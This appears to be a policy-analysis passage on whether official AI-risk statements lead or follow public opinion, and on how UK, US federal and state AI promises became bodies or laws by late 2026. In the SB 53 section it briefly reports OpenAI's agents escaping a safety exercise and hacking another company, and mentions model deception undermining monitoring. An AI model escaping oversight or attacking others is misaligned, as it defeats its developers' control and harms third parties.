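Governments also brief journalists before announcements, so stories about a speech may appear before the speech itself. The press then seems to lead the government, even though the government supplied the story. Monthly data make a speech on the 3rd and headlines on the 4th look simultaneous, but weekly data may miss the response of a committee that takes months to reply. Two unrelated series that both grow for years can also seem to predict each other, so researchers often analyse changes rather than totals.

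### American presidents and the public

In *Presidential Rhetoric and Agenda Setting* (1995), Jeffrey Cohen found that presidents could lead the public agenda. He measured how much attention they gave each policy area in the State of the Union address, their annual speech to Congress. He compared this with Gallup polls from 1953 to 1989 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. When presidents paid more attention to the economy, foreign policy or civil rights, public concern about that area rose, even after he allowed for earlier concern and actual conditions. Mentioning an issue seemed to be enough, without any argument, and popular presidents had no more effect than unpopular ones. Except on foreign policy, the effect wore off within a year.

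Others then looked for influence in the opposite direction. Cummins (2006), in *The President's Domestic Agenda, Divided Government, and the Relationship to the Public*, reports that Hill (1998) found the public and the president influencing each other on the economy and foreign policy, but not on civil rights. Cummins himself counted sentences in the addresses from 1954 to 2000 and compared them with polls taken before and after each speech. The effects went both ways, and he gives their size:

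| Issue | When the president said more | When the public was already more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 15 more sentences went with about 2 points more public concern, and slightly over 1 point by the end of the year | 2 points more concern went with about 10 more sentences |
| Crime | No clear effect at first; 9 more sentences went with nearly 4 points more concern by the end of the year | 7.5 points more concern went with about 2 more sentences, a result that could be chance |
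| Health and social welfare | 10 more sentences went with about 2 points more concern | No clear effect |

If public concern about AI responded to presidential speeches as concern about education does, 15 extra sentences on AI in the State of the Union address might persuade one American in fifty to call it the country's most important problem. That would be a small change for education but a large one for AI, which hardly anyone names.

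*Who Influences Whom?* (Edwards and Wood, 1999) used weekly data from 1984 to 1994 on five issues and found that presidents mostly reacted to the media and to world events. The president followed the media on crime, relations with the Soviet Union and the Arab-Israeli conflict. He led on health care, and on education the president and the media influenced each other.

The two approaches produced different results partly because they measured different things. Edwards and Wood counted everything presidents said or wrote in public, and used media coverage where Cohen had used polls. Cummins argues that counting every statement equally hides the effect of the few that millions of people watch. That is plausible, but even in his results, public concern about an issue was only a few points higher when the year's most prominent speech included many more sentences about it.

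Rutledge (2009), in *Agenda Setting and Presidential Power in the United States*, suspected that five issues were too few and a week was too short. He ran the test on 19 policy areas over the 216 months from 1983 to 2000, using presidential messages, days of congressional hearings and *New York Times* stories. The table shows how many areas each led in.

| Pair | First leads | Second leads | Each influences the other | No clear link |
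|---|---|---|---|---|
| President and Congress | 6 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| President and newspaper | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Congress and newspaper | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

Presidents had more influence here than in the earlier weekly data, and Congress mostly followed. Rutledge tested six directions of influence in each of 19 areas, 114 tests in all, and counted a result as positive if it had up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. If there had been no real influence anywhere, he would still have expected about 11 positive results. He got 40, so most are probably real, but the result for any one area could easily be due to chance. In "space, science, technology, and communications", the area that would include AI, the newspaper led both the president and Congress, who also influenced each other.

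### Britain and Denmark

British governments set out their legislative plans about once a year in a speech that the monarch reads to Parliament. Jennings and John (2009), in *The Dynamics of Political Attention*, compared the Queen's Speeches of 1960 to 2001 with Gallup polls asking the public to name the most important problem. Their method, an *error-correction model*, assumes that public concern and government attention have a normal long-run relationship. If concern about health jumps and the next speech barely mentions it, later speeches should gradually close the gap. They found that governments did respond in this way on several issues, including health and the economy.

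The response isn't always gradual. *Punctuations and Turning Points in British Politics* (John and Jennings, 2010) sorted the contents of the speeches from 1940 to 2005 by topic and described sudden shifts in attention and long periods of stability. *Representation, Agendas and Institutions* (Bevan and Jennings, 2014), which covers Britain and the United States from 1951 to 2003, attributes differences in responsiveness partly to *friction*, meaning how hard it is to change course. An institution with high friction may ignore public concern for years and then react all at once. If that happened with AI, a test that covered only the previous week or month would miss it.

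In Denmark, Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Peter Mortensen (2010) found that opposition parties were freer than governing parties to keep returning to issues that suited them. Governing parties more often had to respond to whatever other parties were discussing, because people expect a government to have an answer to everything. This fits the 33-parliament study, in which opposition members were more likely to present AI as a threat to workers. It fits the British debate less well, since Alex Sobel, who introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, belonged to the governing party.

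Barberá and colleagues (2019) studied tweets by members of Congress and the public in 2013 and 2014. They found that legislators were more likely to follow public discussion of an issue than to lead it, and were especially responsive to their own supporters. On older issues, then, official attention often follows public attention, but a head of government can sometimes lead it for a while by giving a subject a prominent place in a major speech.

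### Who wrote about AI in Sweden?

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023, which happened to be the day before Sunak's speech on losing control of AI. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. They classified each article's main argument as concerning a short-term risk (a concrete problem in the present or near future), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential one), or no risk.

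Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and people from companies co-wrote the other four. The number of articles increased sharply after the release of ChatGPT. Those about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks only modestly. In total, 31 articles concerned short-term risks, 11 long-term risks and 32 no risk.

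No politician wrote about long-term risks, nor did any of the computer scientists. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on the subject. Whether Swedish newspaper readers came across the idea of extinction therefore depended on a few people.

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians were steering the debate. This is reasonable if it means that academics wrote most of the articles, but the researchers did not test whether anyone followed them. Academics may dominate opinion pages because editors like experts, while politicians can also speak in parliament and on television. The published figures are also slightly unreliable, since the table that sorts the articles by risk covers only 12 of the politicians' 14. Articles about short-term risks became more common, but so did the other kinds, so the increase doesn't prove that the balance moved towards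 short-term risks.

Swedish politicians led public opinion on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s, according to research by Sören Holmberg cited by Bruinsma and colleagues. Voters came to share the opinions of their parties' representatives, rather than the reverse. Holmberg studied people's opinions rather than who wrote about the technology, so the contrast with AI may be smaller than it looks. Still, politicians are unlikely to have made newspaper readers concerned about long-term risks through articles that never made those risks their main argument.

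### American officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected county, city and township officials the same questions before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They surveyed 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in the spring of 2023.

| Opinion | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
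| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The figure in the first row changed by 18 points, and with samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about six. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Republican officials may think differently now, after two years of a Republican president who opposes new regulation.

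The second survey ended in June 2023, before von der Leyen and Sunak quoted the extinction statement and before Joe Biden issued his executive order on AI safety, so those leaders' statements can't have caused the change. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, and the pause letter of March 2023 is another, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences.

The officials' change of mind about regulation also didn't mean that they were about to act themselves. In the two surveys combined, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% said they would not feel well enough informed to make them.

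More recent evidence about legislators comes from their speeches and signed letters rather than polls. The share of parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI or automation was still rising in early 2026, and more than 70 British MPs and peers backed a ban on superintelligence that September. But legislators choose whether to speak or sign, so this evidence can't replace a survey of all legislators.

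### Did worry about AI affect the elections of November 2026?

Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026, less than four months after the OpenAI incident became public. If public concern leads politicians, it should have changed what candidates promised or how people voted, but neither effect has been established.

The polls gave little reason to expect AI to change many votes. Few voters ranked it among their most important issues, and neither party had a clear lead on it, so voters who feared AI often had no obvious party to choose.

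Candidates are harder to assess. Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence two months before the election. The timing could reflect a bid for votes or a reaction to the summer's incidents. Sanders can't have been trying to save his own seat, though, because he doesn't face re-election until 2030.

Campaign money also makes this question harder to answer. In August 2025 investors and executives in the AI industry, including Andreessen Horowitz, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A candidate who changed position on AI in 2026 may therefore have been responding to donors rather than voters. Such groups can also target a candidate over AI policy but run advertisements about other issues, so a defeat after heavy spending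 would be weak evidence of what voters thought about AI.

Data centres are a better place to look for an effect on elections, because each has a specific location. A researcher could compare districts where companies plan to build them with similar districts where they don't. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity in Georgia after a campaign about power bills in which data centres were an issue. AI may affect elections through household costs well before many people base their vote on whether anyone can control it.

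### What the order of events suggests

The American polls offer a rough check on whether leaders' warnings increase public concern. Pew had recorded the big rise in general concern about AI by August 2023, before the main speeches of that autumn. At the end of 2024, fewer Americans feared that AI would end the human race than in April 2023, although we would have expected more to fear it if the speeches had increased public concern. That fear had grown again by June 2025, even though the Paris declaration had not mentioned catastrophe.

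The check is crude because few Americans will have heard Sunak or von der Leyen. National averages can also hide influence. If Trump calmed his supporters while alarming his opponents, for example, the two effects could cancel out.

Public concern didn't obviously lead official statements either. It was rising again while the summit declarations became blander, and in Britain the new ideas in ministers' language in autumn 2026 came mostly from expert advice and incidents. Cohen's finding in a later book that American presidents responded to the public more when choosing issues than when working out the details of policy may help to explain this. Similarly, public worry could encourage a prime minister to talk about AI without determining whether he talks about jobs, deepfakes or machines that improve themselves.

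The evidence weakly favours the view that official statements about AI risk follow the agenda more than they lead it, and that they follow experts and events more closely than voters. The support is weak because none of the AI evidence here is a lagged test, the best-documented sequence comes from one country in one autumn, and governments can also create events, as Britain did with the Bletchley summit.

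Britain's record is now long enough for a proper test. The roughly 200 weeks from January 2023 to the end of November 2026 provide almost as many observations as Rutledge had from monthly data. A researcher could count ministers' statements, newspaper stories and parliamentary questions for each week and mark the serious incidents. Counting particular ideas as well as AI risk in general would also be useful. If newspapers and MPs took up recursive self-improvement mainly after Burnham spoke about it on 30 November, he followed his advisers but led almost everyone else.

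## When do official words become law, money or institutions?

A government that describes a danger as experts do still has to decide what to do about it. Four promises about advanced AI had different results. Rishi Sunak's government opened AISI a week after he announced it. Labour still had not introduced its promised law on the most powerful models after two and a half years. Joe Biden imposed duties on American developers by executive order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws of their own.

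### AISI has money but no powers

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 26 October 2023, and it opened at the Bletchley summit the following week. It opened so quickly because it took over the staff and money of the taskforce that the government had funded in April. The chair of a Lords committee remarked on the taskforce's "continual name changes" during a minister's evidence session, published by UK Parliament. Sunak's speech therefore mostly made permanent a body the government was already funding.

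In the speech, Sunak said the institute would test new types of AI so that Britain understood what each new model could do. The institute has done much of this, and had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament. It has more than 100 technical staff and spends roughly £66 million a year. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

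AISI also survived the change to a Labour government in 2024, and in November 2026 Andy Burnham gave Sunak the credit for a "global asset", according to Byrne's transcript. But Labour changed its remit. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would instead work with the Home Office on other present harms, namely crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

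The institute's main weakness, since its founding, has been that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Leading companies agreed at Bletchley to testing before release, but Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by the time of the 2024 election AISI had been unable to get some developers' models. A committee of MPs wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused.

AISI's access to models also depended on the US government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a *Telegraph* report that the Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give AISI new models before release, and had reversed that decision by 11 October. The request may explain why Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from AISI in September. A British law alone would not have solved this problem, because the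 companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

If companies stopped sharing unreleased models, the AI Security Institute could still test open-weight models, which anyone can download. The institute has found that recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open models would therefore give it a rough idea of what companies' closed models could do, but only months after their release.

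People who want AISI to be stronger disagree about whether it should become a regulator. ControlAI wants it to set and enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making it independent of ministers but argues against regulatory powers, because companies might stop trusting it. That argument is good if companies show a trusted adviser things that no law could force them to reveal, such as half-finished models or their engineers' doubts, but much weaker if they can withhold the model altogether. Parliament could also give another body the power to demand access and leave the testing to AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted statutory powers of access.

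In January 2025 the government said it would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its *voluntary* collaboration with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). ControlAI describes this as a promise to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one, which suggests a bigger change than the government promised. Parliament could pass such a law without giving AISI any power over companies, and it had not passed one by December 2026.

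### Britain's promised law

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech in July, the government committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

For a few months the promise became firmer. In November 2024 Kyle said the law would come within a year. In January 2025 the government agreed with a committee of MPs that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, and said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on its proposals, SCL reported. In February *The Guardian* reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle wanted a larger bill, which would take at least another year. Liz Kendall, who replaced him in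 September, preferred action in specific areas.

By April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was telling MPs that Britain should regulate most AI where people use it, through the regulator for the school, bank or hospital concerned. This was consistent with the manifesto pledge, which concerned only a handful of companies, but he did not mention that exception. Peers had noticed the delay, and in a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one called for AI principles in statute and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

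The summer's incidents revived the idea of legal powers, but in a different bill. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. In mid-October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and punish those that refused. A developer could come within the bill's scope if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

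Smith opposes the clause and describes it in the broadest terms. She also objects, reasonably, that the government introduced it late, leaving Parliament only about a day to examine it. If ministers obtain and use such a power, they will have indirectly kept part of the manifesto promise. But ministers could choose when to use it, and developers would have no standing duty to make their models safe.

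On 30 November an MP asked Burnham about a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he thought the common international principles of the Manchester Compact should come first. He accepted that the cyber-security bill did not fully deal with the problem, but gave no timetable for another bill. The government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights ten days earlier had stressed the role of existing regulators. If ministers wait until the G20 summit of November 2027 to legislate, they will have less than two years before the next general election, due by August 2029.

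The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. According to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026), he rejected compulsory independent testing because the leading developers are in the United States and China and might respond by keeping their technology from Britain. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that he warned Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed a law. Interview remarks are weak evidence of settled policy, but these agree with what Burnham had told MPs. They are harder to reconcile with the October clause, unless ministers want to be able to demand tests in an emergency without requiring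 them routinely.

Reynolds has identified a real drawback. Britain has a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union, so companies could release their models there later without losing much. However, Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that indicates how large the drawback might be. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU has binding rules for advanced models and Britain has none, yet the difference is only four percentage points, and other European laws, such as those on data protection, may account for some of it. Some releases were delayed or withheld in Britain too, so avoiding an AI law does not guarantee prompt access.

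In the same sentence of its manifesto, Labour also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law a year later, in June 2025, made it a crime to create such images of adults without their consent. The same government and Parliament dealt with both promises. But a Conservative peer, Baroness Owen, had already introduced a bill on deepfakes, few people were willing to defend making the images, and no company was likely to withhold a model because a user might go to prison.

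### Biden's order, and what survived it

In July 2023 Biden said he would take executive action on AI in the weeks ahead. He signed the order fourteen weeks later, on 30 October, four days after Sunak's speech. It gave federal agencies well over a hundred tasks, many of them about present harms such as housing discrimination and unlabelled synthetic images.

Its main provision on advanced AI applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Their developers had to tell the Department of Commerce:

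- what training they were doing or planning
- who owned the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft
- how the model had performed in safety tests, including attempts to make it misbehave

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report their locations and computing power. Biden could demand this without a new law because the Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president require information from industry for national defence.

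Companies only had to report. A company whose tests produced alarming results could send them to the department and release the model anyway. No publicly known model had passed the main threshold when Biden signed the order, so few companies had much to report at first. The White House announced in January 2024, at the 90-day deadline, that it had begun using the Act to compel reports. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized it.

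The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it. This promise about AI was easy to keep because Biden had issued the order with only a signature, and Trump could repeal it the same way.

The reporting duty ended after less than fifteen months, but some of the order's other results lasted longer. Federal agencies had appointed chief AI officers, and Trump's budget office told them in April 2025 to keep the position. The American AI safety institute, which Biden's administration had created alongside the order, became CAISI and continued to test models. Technical guidance on the risks of generative AI remained available. The threshold of 10^26 operations reappeared in state law.

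### Three states regulate developers

On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. In his veto message Newsom promised to keep working on the subject, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026.

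SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes listed in the definition include a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and must not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

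That fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it applies to. The law also defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's monitoring and shows that the risk of catastrophe is materially higher, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked another company in 2026, nobody was physically hurt, so the law may not have required a report.

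New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Companies with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

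Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Burnham wanted independent experts to check how developers manage risk, and the Illinois law requires a version of this. However, an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own plan may not assess whether the plan is any good.

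Unlike the Sanders-Casar bill, none of these laws would stop anyone from building a more powerful model. Federal leaders have still tried to limit state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to penalise states that regulated AI. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down.

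The state laws also weaken Reynolds's argument that no single country could pass an AI law. California is a special case because many leading developers are based there, but most are not based in New York or Illinois. Those states can still regulate the companies because the companies want to do business there. Britain has a larger economy than either state, though a company can't easily withdraw from one American state while serving the rest of the country.

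### Comparing the four

| Promise | Result by early December 2026 | Time taken | Did it bind developers? | Did it outlive a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, October 2023 | A research body with over 100 technical staff | One week, building on an existing taskforce | No | Yes, with a new name and remit |
| British law on the most powerful models, June 2024 | No bill; a proposed clause in a cyber-security bill | Unfinished after 30 months | No | Labour is still in office, but the promise has weakened under its second prime minister |
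| Biden's order, promised July 2023 | Compulsory reports for under 15 months; new offices and guidance | 14 weeks to the order, then three months to the first demands for reports | Yes, to report | The reporting duty did not; some offices and guidance did |
| State laws, from September 2024 | Laws in three states, one of them in force | A year from Newsom's veto to California's law | Yes, to publish plans and report incidents, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Not yet tested in California, where Newsom leaves office in January 2027 |

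*Control of the instrument*, meaning the ability to act without anyone else's consent, helps explain how quickly official words become policy. Sunak could create a research body inside a department, and Biden could sign an order. But Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in 2024 and could have passed an AI law more easily than most governments, so lack of control does not explain why it didn't. Control also makes a policy easier to reverse, because the next leader usually has it too.

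*Low cost* explains more, if it includes political losses as well as money. AISI cost little by government standards, and the state laws mostly required large companies to publish and follow plans of a kind that several had already written. A British law would have cost the Treasury little, but ministers feared losing investment, access to models and Washington's goodwill. They acted on the losses they expected, whether or not those expectations were accurate.

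A *ready-made proposal* seems useful but not sufficient. AISI had the taskforce, California had its vetoed bill and the experts' report, and New York could borrow from California. Britain had proposals too. The government said in January 2025 that it had some of its own, and the Tony Blair Institute and others had published theirs. But ministers had not agreed on one, and as late as October 2026 Breese found them divided over which risks the rules should address.

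*Weak opposition* affected what the policies contained as well as whether they survived. Companies had little reason to resist a testing body they could refuse to work with. In California and New York, where developers and investors lobbied hard, the bills became law only after legislators removed their toughest provisions. Biden's order met little effective resistance at first, but within nine months the Republican Party had promised to repeal it.

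*Deadlines* fit the pattern best. AISI had to be ready for the summit, Biden gave his officials 90 days to start collecting reports, and American governors have a limited time in which to sign or veto a bill. The British consultation, by contrast, was due only "shortly". But ministers who mean to act are more willing to set a date, so the lack of a deadline could be a sign of weak commitment rather than a reason for the delay.

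Four cases can suggest such causes but can't prove them. There are more possible explanations than cases, and the British bill differed from the other three in both its expected cost and its lack of a deadline, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. All four promises were also prominent, and the many minor ones that governments quietly dropped might show a different pattern. The two halves of Labour's manifesto sentence make a better comparison because so much else was the same, but the ban on deepfakes was cheaper, less controversial and closer to a finished draft, so the effects of those differences can't be separated.
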